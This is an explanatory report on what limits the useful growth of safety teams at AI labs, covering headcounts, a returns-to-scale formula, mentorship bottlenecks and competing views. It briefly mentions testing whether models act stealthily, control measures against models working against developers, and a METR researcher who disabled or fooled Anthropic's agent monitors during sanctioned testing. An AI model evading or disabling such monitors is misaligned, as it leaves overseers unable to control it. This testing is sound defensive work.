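# Talent, mentorship and coordination limits on growing safety teams at AI labs

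## What a safety team produces and what falling returns would mean

A safety team is the staff at an AI developer who mainly study or try to reduce harm from the developer's own models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other frontier labs (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems) have such teams. The teams are small relative to their companies, and many people who worry about AI would like them to be much bigger.

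A safety team twice as large may not do twice as much work. Researchers and managers offer several reasons: experienced researchers are scarce, few people can train newcomers, coordination takes time, and the good problems may run out. These limits work quite differently, though people tend to call them all diminishing returns in conversation. A shortage of experienced people is not really a case of diminishing returns.

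### Research and implementation

Google DeepMind has had a safety team since 2016. In an early 2025 hiring post, it divided the team's work into two themes, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. AGI Alignment includes amplified oversight (methods that help people judge AI work they could not check unaided) and mechanistic interpretability (working out what the computations inside a model do). Frontier Safety means writing and carrying out the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's public policy on severe risks from its most capable models. The team's goals for 2025 included publishing a safety roadmap, testing whether a model can act stealthily, and showing that some form of debate, a method of overseeing AI systems, beats strong alternatives on a realistic task.

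Other teams work closer to the product. Andrea Vallone founded the Model Policy research team at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she led work there on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or a mental health crisis.

Safety work divides into research, which tries out new methods, and implementation, which builds methods into the models that customers use. MATS Research, which runs a mentoring programme for people entering the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that frontier companies treat these as distinct roles. An implementer has to cut harmful outputs without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Outsiders cannot study that work, and it requires senior software engineering skill that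 usually takes years in industry to learn, so labs fill the posts largely from their own engineering staff.

The balance seems to be shifting from research towards implementation. In a later hiring post, Google DeepMind expected a growing share of its safety team's effort to go into applying its research. It also expected to start relying substantially on its control measures (safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its developer) soon. The team said it had less freedom than before to hire excellent people first and find them a role afterwards, because it had taken on more ongoing duties.

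The value of an extra person depends on whether the work is implementation or research. A new model needs its safeguards, and a team that is too small leaves some of them unbuilt. Once the team is large enough to build them all, another person probably adds little until the next model. Research has no such stopping point, because an extra researcher can start another project, provided a worthwhile one exists and somebody can recognize it. Any single figure for "the returns to a safety team" averages over both kinds of work.

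### How many people there are

The labs do not publish the size of their safety teams, and they declined to give numbers to a Bloomberg columnist. For her March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to estimate them from outside. Glass.ai estimated that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The four labs had more than 11,000 employees in total, so roughly one in thirty worked full time on safety.

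Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and it counted generously. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who report flaws for a bounty, and fellows on temporary contracts. It will still have missed anyone whose public profile gives no hint of safety work, and it left out every developer beyond those four. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none of them offered a better figure. Anthropic added that safety runs through all its key teams and that 119 materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risk. That objection has some merit for implementation work, because many implementers come from ordinary engineering teams, but it would be stronger if Anthropic had given a number.

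Anthropic's total headcount does not help much in estimating the share. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*, a French report on Anthropic's stock-market filing, gives about 5,300 employees for the third quarter of 2026, five times the number at the end of 2024. Dividing 119 by 5,300 gives 2.2%, but the 119 dates from spring and the company was growing very quickly, so the share in March was probably higher.

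*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* is the best available count for the whole field. It estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Its figures for individual organisations, 30 people at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, are far lower than Glass.ai's method would produce. It infers team sizes largely from research agendas and publications, so it counts dedicated research teams and mostly misses staff who work on safety part of the time. Subtracting the 373 from the 600 therefore would not show how many technical people work outside the labs.

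A lab's safety team has between a couple of dozen and over a hundred people, depending on who counts as a member. The average across the four labs in Glass.ai's data is about 93.

### Average product, marginal product and the returns exponent

Average product is a team's total output divided by the number of people on it. Marginal product is the extra output from adding one more person. Suppose a team of 50 completes 100 units of work a year. Its average product is 2. If a 51st person would raise the total to 101, the marginal product is 1, so a manager who used the average to predict the new hire's contribution would overestimate it.

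Economists often link the two with a simple formula:

output = A × N^λ

N is the number of people. A stands for everything else that makes the team productive, such as its computing power, its tools and the quality of its people and plans. λ (lambda) is the returns exponent. When λ = 1, doubling the team doubles output. When λ is between 0 and 1, output still grows with headcount, but more slowly than headcount does.

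Average product is output divided by N, which gives A × N^(λ−1). Marginal product is the slope of output with respect to N, which gives λ × A × N^(λ−1). The second expression is just λ times the first, so

marginal product = λ × average product

A manager who knows what the team produces per head, and who has a view of λ, can read off what the next hire should bring. With λ = 0.5 the next hire brings half of what the average member does. Here is that case for a team that produces 100 units with 50 people:

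| People | Total output | Average product | Marginal product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 141 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Going from 50 to 100 people multiplies output by 2^0.5, or 1.41. The fifty newcomers add 41 units between them, about 0.83 each, where the original fifty managed 2 each. To double output the lab needs 200 people. (The 0.5 is there for easy arithmetic; published estimates of λ for research are a separate matter.)

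Even with λ below 1, another hire can be worthwhile, depending on what a unit of output is worth and what a person costs. If A is large, a team with steeply falling returns can still be the best place in the company to put another researcher. The formula has three limits. Every doubling of the team in it raises output by the same proportion, whether from 5 to 10 people or from 500 to 1,000. With λ above zero, it can't represent a hire who reduces output. It also treats all staff as alike, which is only safe when the mix of senior and junior people stays the same as the team grows.

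Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's safety team, gave a rare estimate from inside a lab in a footnote to the 2025 post. He expected an increase of up to 25% in people to have about ten times the impact of the same percentage increase in computing power. If we add computing power C to the formula, so that output = A × N^λ × C^γ, his guess implies that λ is about ten times γ. It doesn't determine λ, but if λ is at most 1, then γ is at most about 0.1, and doubling the team's computing power would have raised output by at most about 7%. This is one manager's guess about one team in early 2025, from a post meant to recruit people.

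### Growing fast and being large

Shah warned in that footnote that if the increase is above 25% and happens quickly enough, the marginal person can become a net loss. His claim is about the speed of growth rather than the size of the team.

Some invented numbers show the mechanism. Take a team of 50 with 15 senior researchers, people who can choose research directions, work without supervision and supervise others. Suppose each new hire adds nothing for six months and takes up a quarter of one senior colleague's time. That half-year is the hire's ramp-up time, the period before a new person adds more than the help they need. Ten hires use up two and a half seniors, which is painful but tolerable. Fifty hires at once use up twelve and a half of the fifteen, and most of the team's research stops. Six months later the newcomers can work, the seniors get their time back, and the cost is gone.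 Had the lab brought in the same fifty people over three years, it would hardly have noticed. (How many juniors a senior person can really carry is an empirical question, and the quarter here is only a placeholder.)

A team that has settled at 100 people has a different problem, because more colleagues need to know what each project is doing, more projects overlap, and more decisions need somebody's agreement. This doesn't fade with time, though a lab can reduce it by reorganising. Some of it comes from the size of the company rather than of the team. Shah conceded that Google's bureaucracy adds delay, but argued that it reduces output only a little because researchers work on other projects in the meantime.

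λ describes the lasting kind. It compares a settled team of 50 with a settled team of 100. Anyone who measures output in the year after a hiring spree will find that the new people seem to have added very little, and may conclude that λ is close to zero, when all they have caught is the ramp-up. The practical advice differs too. Where the temporary cost is the problem, the lab should hire the same people more slowly. Where the lasting cost is, hiring slowly only postpones the disappointment.

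### One more senior, one more junior, one more dollar

Because people differ, the question of what one more person would add is two questions, and what more money would add is a third.

Another senior researcher brings their own research and the capacity to supervise others, so the marginal product is likely to be high. MATS Research found technical organisations short of such people. Another junior researcher brings labour but needs supervision. A junior may be well worth hiring if the team's seniors have time to spare, but otherwise adds little, or takes attention from people who would have used it better. Juniors are not hard to find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of hiring evidence, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships (paid research placements, usually a few months under a mentor) in 2026 alone. That is around twice the number of people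 working in the entire field in 2025, by the count above.

The value of one more dollar depends on what the dollar can buy:

gain from a dollar = gain from a hire × hires the dollar brings in

In Anthropic's filing, staff costs came to about $322,000 per employee for the third quarter of 2026, most of it in shares. At that rate, an extra $10 million pays for fewer than eight average employees for a year. If the lab already has money for posts it cannot fill, the extra money pays for no one, and its benefit is close to zero however good the missing people would be.

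So when a manager complains that "we cannot find people", the complaint is about the second factor, the number of hires that money brings in. It implies that a dollar has low value but that an able senior hire would have high value, since a team would not keep a post open for years unless it expected the person who filled it to contribute. MATS Research reported this pattern, with too few people to supervise newcomers even where funding exists. None of this is evidence that able hires bring falling returns.

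The complaint may instead mean that nobody suitable will accept the salary on offer. In that case more money still helps, partly by moving people between labs. When Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic, Anthropic gained a senior researcher, but the move didn't directly add anyone to the field. The complaint may also mean that the lab could hire plenty of people but nobody good enough. If it hires anyway, working down its list of candidates, output per head will fall as it grows. To an outsider that looks like a low λ, although an able person would add as much as ever.

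By contrast, some of the larger organisations in the MATS Research interviews had the capacity to take on more people but could not because of internal headcount rules. A team like that needs permission and budget to hire, so a donor or executive who assumes that "safety is talent-constrained" would make the wrong decision.

### What counts as output

So far "output" has had no specified unit, which simplifies the algebra but makes measurement impossible. A safety team produces papers, safeguards that run in deployed models and, ideally, a lower chance of disaster. Gains in one of these do not reliably bring gains in the others.

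Papers are the easiest output to count. Shah compared paper counts using a method he called very dumb. Google DeepMind and Anthropic published similar numbers of AGI safety papers over 2023 and 2024, but Anthropic probably had a substantially larger team, so Google DeepMind looked more productive per person. If the two teams were points on the same curve, λ would be near zero, meaning Anthropic's extra staff contributed almost nothing. More likely, the teams differ in other ways, or Anthropic's staff did work that never became a paper. Shah said a proper comparison would need to include unpublished work, which is hard to estimate from outside. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which tries to measure the safety share of the companies' research, begins with a similar caution that its measurement is accurate but its link to what matters is doubtful.

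Even papers can be hard to credit to a team. In the year before the 2025 post, about ten members of Google DeepMind's team supervised around 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. A measure of the team's value to the field should include those papers, but a measure of its value to Google would probably leave most of them out, making the ten supervisors look rather unproductive.

Safeguards are closer to the goal of reducing risk, but they are harder to add up. One monitor on a product with hundreds of millions of users could matter more than a dozen on research prototypes, and much of the credit may belong to engineers outside the safety team. Nobody can observe the reduction in risk itself, because that would require knowing how often things would have gone wrong without the team.

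The choice of measure can even reverse the answer. If a team doubles in size and moves half its people from research to implementation, it may publish no more papers than before. Measured by paper count, its λ would be zero, even though its safeguards first reached the models people use during those same years.

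## Four views on how far a safety team can usefully grow

People in AI safety disagree about what stops a lab's safety team from growing. Hiring managers tend to say a team runs out of people who can supervise newcomers. Some research leaders say there is work to do but too few able people to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, wants new organisations to take on much of the growth. Several people who have left OpenAI say its problem is something other than headcount. Some people hold more than one of these views, because each is about a slightly different problem.

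### Supervision runs out first

Hiring managers, research leads and funders interviewed by MATS Research said that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops. In their account, an organisation that grows quickly uses up its mentoring capacity and can no longer take on anyone who needs much training. It then looks for people who can set their own research agenda and work alone almost from the start. Because there are few such people, posts stay open even as capable juniors are rejected.

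This explains how organisations can complain that they cannot find people in a year when more than 2,000 people finish safety fellowships. It also explains why a bad hire does so much harm. The organisation loses months of a senior researcher's attention as well as the salary, so managers prefer people whom they or a trusted colleague have already worked with. This preference is sensible for each organisation, but it probably slows the whole field, because each senior researcher has worked closely with a limited number of people.

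A large team can still work well, but the numbers of seniors and juniors have to grow together, and the scarcer group limits how fast the team can grow. Take the hypothetical team of 50 from the previous section, with 15 seniors and 35 juniors. If each senior can supervise two juniors well, the team can support only 30 juniors, so the lab should hire three more seniors before it takes on another junior. If each can supervise three, the team can support 45 juniors and could take on ten more now.

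The argument therefore depends heavily on how many juniors a senior can supervise, and MATS Research, which calls its report a synthesis of impressions, gives no number. Its interviewees came from think tanks, nonprofits, funders and government bodies as well as labs. Headcount rules held back some of the larger organisations, so the supervision limit may most affect small, young ones. The limit may or may not constrain a frontier lab's safety team.

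### The work is there and the people are missing

Beth Barnes founded METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do and how dangerous they might be. She told Business Insider that METR had raised a lot of money but was struggling to hire enough researchers, and that the problem was talent. At the time METR had around 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Paying all 35 people the top advertised salary would cost about $17.6 million a year, so the new commitments alone would cover four years of salaries. METR would surely hire more people if it could find the right ones.

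METR gave its donors a more optimistic account in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June. It credited "strong interest from candidates" for several excellent hires, some from top PhD programmes. METR has reason to sound optimistic to donors, but both accounts can be true. It may have plenty of strong applicants and still find few who can run an independent evaluation of a frontier model, and Barnes's worry was about that smaller group.

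Google DeepMind's safety team makes a similar claim from inside a lab. It believes that it could speed up its kind of work with more people, and thinks it plausible that nobody else would have done much of that work, because few other researchers concentrate on systems far more capable than today's. Being inside the company also helps, since staff can use frontier models, information about how the company trained them and a lot of computing power. The best argument for a bigger lab team is that a new member may do work that would otherwise not get done, whereas someone joining a crowded field partly repeats what others are doing.

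The team made this claim in a recruitment post and did not estimate the size of the gain. It is also very selective, and very few candidates reach the last stage of its hiring process. The claim is therefore about adding people as good as the current staff, and does not cover whether the team would gain from hiring the next hundred candidates on its list.

METR is not a lab and has no product to protect, so it does none of the implementation work that labs do. Its 35 people also need far less coordination than a team of 120. Barnes's experience is good evidence about how hard it is to recruit experienced evaluators, but weak evidence about what a large lab team would do with another hundred people.

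METR also recruits from the same pool as the labs. It recently hired Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from Google DeepMind, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, draws on that pool too. Google DeepMind says that many of the outside researchers its staff have advised now work at the Institute, Anthropic or OpenAI. When one of these organizations hires from another, as Anthropic did when Vallone left OpenAI, it fills its own post but leaves one vacant at the other.

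### Growth should happen in more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn's argument in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) starts from the people whom existing organisations turn away. In the middle of a hiring round at Apollo Research, he thought the applicants to that round alone could staff a handful of new organisations. He guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as much talent as it had places for. The low figure counts people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high one adds those who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. He admitted he had no solid method for either number and was biased as a founder.

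Hobbhahn's argument is mostly about pace. He supposed that making advanced AI safe is about as hard as the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, or the Apollo programme, which employed 400,000. If 100 to 500 people work on the problem now, the field would have to grow roughly a thousandfold. To do that by 2040, a date he took from a public forecast, it would have to grow tenfold every five years. He expected to have less time and wanted tenfold growth every two years. He thought a handful of existing organisations could manage a tenfold increase in about four years, but probably not in two.

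Growth since then has been much slower. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* found that technical safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes ten years. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weak, though, because most of the project's workers built and ran plants, and nobody has shown that AI safety needs an equivalent.

Hobbhahn granted that mentorship is a huge bottleneck, but said that all senior people were juniors once, and that some newcomers have managed people in other industries or have good research instincts from the start. Many capable mentors also work at big labs, where taking on lots of newcomers isn't very attractive. Some people objected that the field lacked good research agendas, and he replied that a new group can spend a year repeating and extending other people's work while it develops its own ideas. He also thought little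 would be lost if a group failed, because most of its staff would otherwise have had no place in the field and could look for another safety job afterwards.

That last step leaves out the founder. A new organisation needs at least one person who can lead it, and a lab would usually like to have that person too. So although hiring juniors takes almost nothing from the rest of the field, losing the founder may set it back a good deal.

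Ajeya Cotra, who then handled technical safety grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, replied to Hobbhahn that seed grants to new organisations, particularly those with young and inexperienced founders, often led to complications that grants for academic research did not. She therefore applied a higher bar to them. She was also the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on funding technical research, so the shortage of experienced people affected funders too.

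Other readers disagreed about whether separate organisations are a good idea. One feared leaks of dangerous information and feuds between groups, and preferred sub-organisations under the firm control of a larger one. Another had once favoured expanding existing organisations, since they already have managers and operations staff. After talking to people who worked in them, this reader concluded that large organisations are harder to run and slower to change direction.

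The formula output = A × N^λ helps here. Put N people into k equal organisations, each with the same A, and the total is

k × A × (N/k)^λ = k^(1−λ) × A × N^λ

With λ = 0.5 and the figures used earlier, one team of 100 people produces 141 units, while four organisations of 25 produce 283 in total. But if each of the four has only half the lab's A, their total falls to 141. A new organisation's A may well be that low if its work needs a lab's models and computing power. The gain also appears only if λ is low because of something inside each organisation, such as the difficulty of coordinating more people. If λ is low because good problems are running out, splitting the team doesn't help, since all four organisations draw on the same problems.

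The gap in access has narrowed for at least one outside organisation. Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can ask it to remove a few narrow kinds of information. Earlier in 2026 a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, testing the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Anthropic's own safety team might otherwise have done this testing.

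This favours outside growth in testing and in some research. Google DeepMind agrees in part. Its team often has project ideas that don't benefit much from being inside a lab, and it encourages staff who like advising outsiders to do so on these projects. But somebody inside the company still has to build the safeguards into the model.

### Headcount is the wrong target

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, in which he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. In an essay for The Atlantic, he gave reasons that had little to do with the team's size. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him blaming a culture that begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they come up. He also said the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted safeguards closer to those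 of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

If Robinson is right, doubling the team would leave the main problem unchanged. More people could run more tests before each launch, but the launch schedule would still determine how much care they could take.

Robinson put the point more sharply on Ezra Klein's show, in remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in his newsletter, thezvi. He said that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering problem, and that the difficulty isn't a lack of resources or effort but that "we don't know how." If nobody knows how to align a much more capable model, extra implementers will have nothing to implement, but extra researchers might find out how. The remark could therefore be a reason to hire more researchers, unless the science mainly needs time. Robinson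 seems to think it needs time, since he wants the new science to come before significantly more capable systems.

Robinson also wants labs to rely more on safety expertise from other industries, which would probably mean hiring or at least consulting people they currently overlook. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely, preventing nuclear meltdowns or keeping the financial system stable. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called this part of the critique correct, and said that safety practices that worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Mowshowitz agreed with Robinson about the culture but thought that even the culture Robinson wants would not be enough for superintelligence. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, improving its real-time monitoring, and pausing training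 or holding back models when it needed to.

Jan Leike had made a related complaint when he resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, saying that safety culture had lost out to product launches (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike had helped lead the Superalignment team, which worked on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI disbanded the team the month he left.

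A team in that position gains little from hiring, because each new person leaves less computing power for the rest. Rohin Shah guesses that extra people matter far more than extra computing power, but he works at Google DeepMind, where the safety team describes its computing power as substantial. His guess probably would not have held for Leike's team.

Shah himself gives this view some support. In an interview with the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, he said he does not expect catastrophic misalignment by default. He thinks researchers will see many of the problems in advance and be able to work on them, though he still considers the danger plausible enough to justify a lot of effort. He was much less hopeful about promises from AI companies, because a company can get out of a public commitment when it wants to.

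Shah recommended outside scrutiny by a few people who spend a long time on the details. His favourite scorecard of the companies, AI Lab Watch, is the work of one man, Zach Stein-Perlman, who may spend only half his time on it. Shah said that doing more work of that kind would be one of his top two choices if he changed career. His view suggests that in governance, a handful of careful people with good access could matter more than a large staff. He was speaking for himself and not for Google, and his own team is advertising for more researchers.

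### Where the views fit together

Shah can hold both positions because they concern different parts of the formula. Culture, computing power and a company's willingness to act on what its safety staff find all belong in A, and doubling A doubles what the next hire adds. A lab would get more from each new person if it fixed the problems Robinson describes, and will get less than it expects if it hires without fixing them. Neither outcome would be strong evidence about λ.

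Culture also affects supervision. Mint reports that OpenAI's safety division lost its head, Johannes Heidecke, and that the company dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. If experienced people leave faster than juniors become able to replace them, a team can mentor fewer newcomers, however many want to join.

The table shows roughly what each view implies about hiring one more person or spending one more dollar. None of these people put it in quite these terms, so some entries are inferences.

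| Position | One more senior researcher | One more junior researcher | More money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewees of MATS Research | High value, since they also supervise | Low unless a mentor has time | Low where posts stay empty |
| Barnes | High, since METR is short of them | Unclear, though METR hires some new PhDs | Low, since METR has plenty |
| Hobbhahn | High, especially as a founder | Useful within six months, given a mentor | High in 2023, as seed grants |
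| Robinson | High if they bring safety experience from another industry | Low while launches set the pace | Low, since resources are not what is missing |

Holders of all four views agree that another experienced person is valuable, although Robinson would look for one in a different place. They disagree mainly about capable junior people who have no mentor. The managers MATS Research interviewed leave most of them out. Hobbhahn would fund groups of up to five of them for a year, at $100,000 to $300,000 per person, and see how they do.

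### The questions that divide them

How far a safety team can usefully grow depends a lot on whether research taste, the skill of judging which problems and experiments are worth doing, can be learned. Senior researchers need it. If it is mostly a rare gift, the supply of senior researchers has a ceiling, and a lab can only get more by hiring them away from other organizations. If it comes with practice, the shortage is partly a result of how young the field is and should ease with time. Hobbhahn's view depends on the second possibility being at least half true, because he expects people with no record as research leaders to grow into the job.

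Even if people can learn to be senior, a team's growth depends on how quickly they do. Suppose that each senior supervises two juniors at a time and one junior in three becomes a senior. The number of seniors then grows by two-thirds with each cohort. A team that starts with 15 seniors has 25 after three years if a cohort takes three years, and 69 if a cohort takes one year. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why two people who agree that supervision is the limit can still disagree about whether a team could be four times larger by the end of the decade.

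Managers may be able to avoid much of the coordination burden by splitting a large team into units that rarely need to consult each other. If so, a lab could grow to several hundred safety staff without much waste, and Hobbhahn's case for separate organisations would lose one of its arguments. His point about the unused applicants would still hold, because it doesn't depend on coordination. If managers can't split the work this way, outside groups look better, at least for work that needs no privileged access.

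A team's useful size also depends on the supply of good problems. Google DeepMind's safety team says it has made many of the easier gains in research on monitoring a model's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). It plans to move on to models whose reasoning people can no longer read in this way. So good problems can run out in one area while the team still has plenty to do. Robinson worries instead that the most important problem is wide open and nobody knows how to approach it. In that case, a larger team helps if more attempts make a breakthrough more likely, but does little if everyone is waiting for the same missing idea.

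Research agents, AI systems that carry out research or coding tasks over many steps, could change all of these answers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI is doing some of the research. That estimate concerns capabilities research, and safety work may not speed up as much. If agents take over work that juniors now do, a senior researcher could run several projects without training anyone, and supervision would no longer limit teams. But somebody has to check what the agents produce, and MATS Research's interviewees say that senior engineers do this far better than juniors. In that case, agents would compete with juniors for the attention of the few senior staff, and juniors would have fewer chances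 to become senior.

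## Are experienced safety researchers scarce, and why?

Most of the evidence that experienced safety researchers are scarce comes from the people trying to hire them. The mentoring programme MATS interviewed 31 people in early 2024 and 23 more in late 2025, and heard about shortages both times. Employers wanted different things in the second round than in the first. The labs also seem to have caused part of the shortage themselves.

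### What employers wanted

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues, covers the first round of interviews. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. The interviewees, who were anonymous, were mostly senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The paper gives a consensus rather than individual answers, so it is often hard to tell how many people held a given opinion.

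They sorted researchers into three types. An Iterator runs experiments quickly and uses each result to choose the next. A Connector finds new research directions by linking theories about advanced AI to feasible experiments. An Amplifier can do useful research but is best at managing people and projects and explaining the work. Few people fit one type exactly, and experienced researchers tend to pick up the strengths of all three.

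| Employer in 2024 | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Labs wanted Iterators because they had a long backlog of experiments. They preferred experienced ones and required very strong software skills, since many good developers get lost in a codebase as large as a frontier lab's. A small organisation usually forms around one Connector's idea and has little use for another Connector. Once it has about 20 staff, it starts to need managers.

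The project by yams and colleagues began as a check on the common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leaders, which they found only partly true. The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there the ability to work with people often mattered more than original ideas. In the comments under the report, yams described a typical request as 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

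A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected in the same discussion that managers were the team's most important hires. The team had struggled to hire them and expected the shortage to limit its growth. yams replied that the two accounts were compatible. One manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a lab needs far fewer managers than Iterators, even if each manager matters more.

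John Teichman of MATS Research conducted all 23 interviews in the second round. Employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. Teichman commented that labs now wanted something like a cross between the two types, or at least Iterators with extremely good research taste.

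The bar for experience seems to have risen too. In 2024, small organisations were happy with Iterators who had only some experience. By late 2025, employers wanted people who could set an agenda and work alone almost immediately. This comparison is rough, because MATS did not ask the same people the same questions twice, and Teichman said that MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up.

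### Why employers became so selective

Employers told MATS Research that they reject capable people because nobody has time to supervise them. This can make sense for each employer even when it is bad for everyone.

Suppose a senior researcher produces 3 units of work a year. Candidate A would produce 1.5 units in the first year but would need a day a week of the senior's time, reducing the senior's output by 0.6 units, so the lab would gain 0.9. Candidate B would produce 1 unit without help, so a lab that looks only at the first year would hire B. In the second year, however, A would work alone and produce 3 units, while B would produce 1.2. Over two years, the lab would gain 3.9 units from A and 2.2 from B.

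A lab should hire an inexperienced researcher if it expects to keep them after training. But if the researcher is likely to leave for a competitor after a year, the lab pays for training that benefits the competitor. Each lab then has a reason to wait for others to do the training. If they all wait, there will be fewer experienced researchers in a few years than any of them would like.

Labs also struggle to tell who can work independently. Organisations told MATS Research that a three-month fellowship is often too short to separate independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Academic references rarely help because, as one organisation put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant." Some managers wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

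According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many of the fellowships meant to solve this problem accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many also leave places unfilled. Either most of the rejected applicants could not do the work, or the programmes are rejecting people they could have used. Reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, and even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later job performance.

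### A few people do most of the research

The shortage may be natural. If a small minority of researchers produces most of the important work, good researchers will be scarce however well the labs train and recruit.

In a classic 1957 study, William Shockley compiled publication and patent counts for researchers at Bell Laboratories, other large laboratories and university departments. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical result in which more than a third of the staff published nothing over four years and a very small fraction wrote most of the papers.

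An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, explains Shockley's reasoning. Output followed a log-normal distribution, in which most people are well below the average and a few are far above it. Shockley suggested that a researcher has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper:

1. thinking of a good problem
2. being able to work on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
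4. deciding when to stop and write it up
5. writing adequately
6. profiting from criticism
7. submitting the paper
8. persisting with changes

If the chances of clearing each of the eight hurdles multiply, someone who is 50% better than average at every one produces about 26 times (1.5^8) as much as the average researcher.

Researchers' salaries vary far less than their output. The best researcher might earn 50 to 100% more than the average one and produce ten times as much. Shockley concluded that a manager with a fixed budget should hire the most productive people, even at a much higher salary. This fits the behavior of safety teams, which would rather leave a post open than fill it with someone ordinary.

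The same model also gives a reason for optimism about training. Someone who gets 10% better at every hurdle produces 1.1^8, or about 2.1, times as much as before. Someone who is 50% better than average at seven hurdles but has a tenth of the average ability at the eighth produces about 1.7 times the average. If a colleague of average ability takes over that one step, output rises to about 17 times the average. A manager who hires people one by one, looking for somebody good at everything, would miss this combination.

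Readers of the blog post also objected that researchers who succeed early get more money, students and collaborators, so some of the gap between people reflects resources rather than ability. They added that a senior person may appear on papers for which many others did the work. Papers are also a poor measure of implementation work, which often produces none.

Unequal ability also makes a growing team appear to have falling returns. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lab, and a candidate one standard deviation above the middle would produce 2.7 times as much as the middle candidate. If the lab could rank them perfectly, the best 50 would produce 26% of the total output of all 1,000, and the next 50 would produce 13%. Hiring 100 people instead of 50 would therefore raise output by only half. In the formula output = A × N^λ, that looks like λ = 0.58, even though no one slowed anyone else down.

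But the lab cannot rank people perfectly. Suppose its ranking has a correlation of only 0.5 with the logarithm of what each candidate would produce. Then the top-ranked 50 would produce 13% of the total and the next 50 about 9%. The first group produces only half as much as before, because the lab has missed many of the best people, but the second group now produces 72% as much as the first, which corresponds to a λ of 0.78. So a lab that selects badly loses less by hiring further down its list. A lab can argue that the people it rejected would have added little only if it believes its hiring process works well.

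### What colleagues lose when a leading scientist dies

Shockley counted each person's papers separately, but an experienced researcher may also make other people more productive. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) measured this by looking at what happened to eminent scientists' co-authors after the scientists died unexpectedly.

Azoulay and colleagues started from 10,349 elite life scientists, chosen by measures such as citations, grants, patents and prizes. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or under and still doing research. The 112 had written papers with 5,267 people on the staff of US medical schools. The team matched 96% of those co-authors with a researcher who had a similar career and publication record but whose own star collaborator had not died. Nobody could have planned around the deaths, so if the two groups diverged afterwards,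 the loss of the star was the likely cause.

The co-authors' output, weighted by how often each journal's articles are cited, fell by about 8% and did not recover. It fell by about 5% even without counting papers written with the star. The fall became statistically clear only after three to four years. Azoulay and colleagues thought this was because the co-authors were still using up the star's last ideas.

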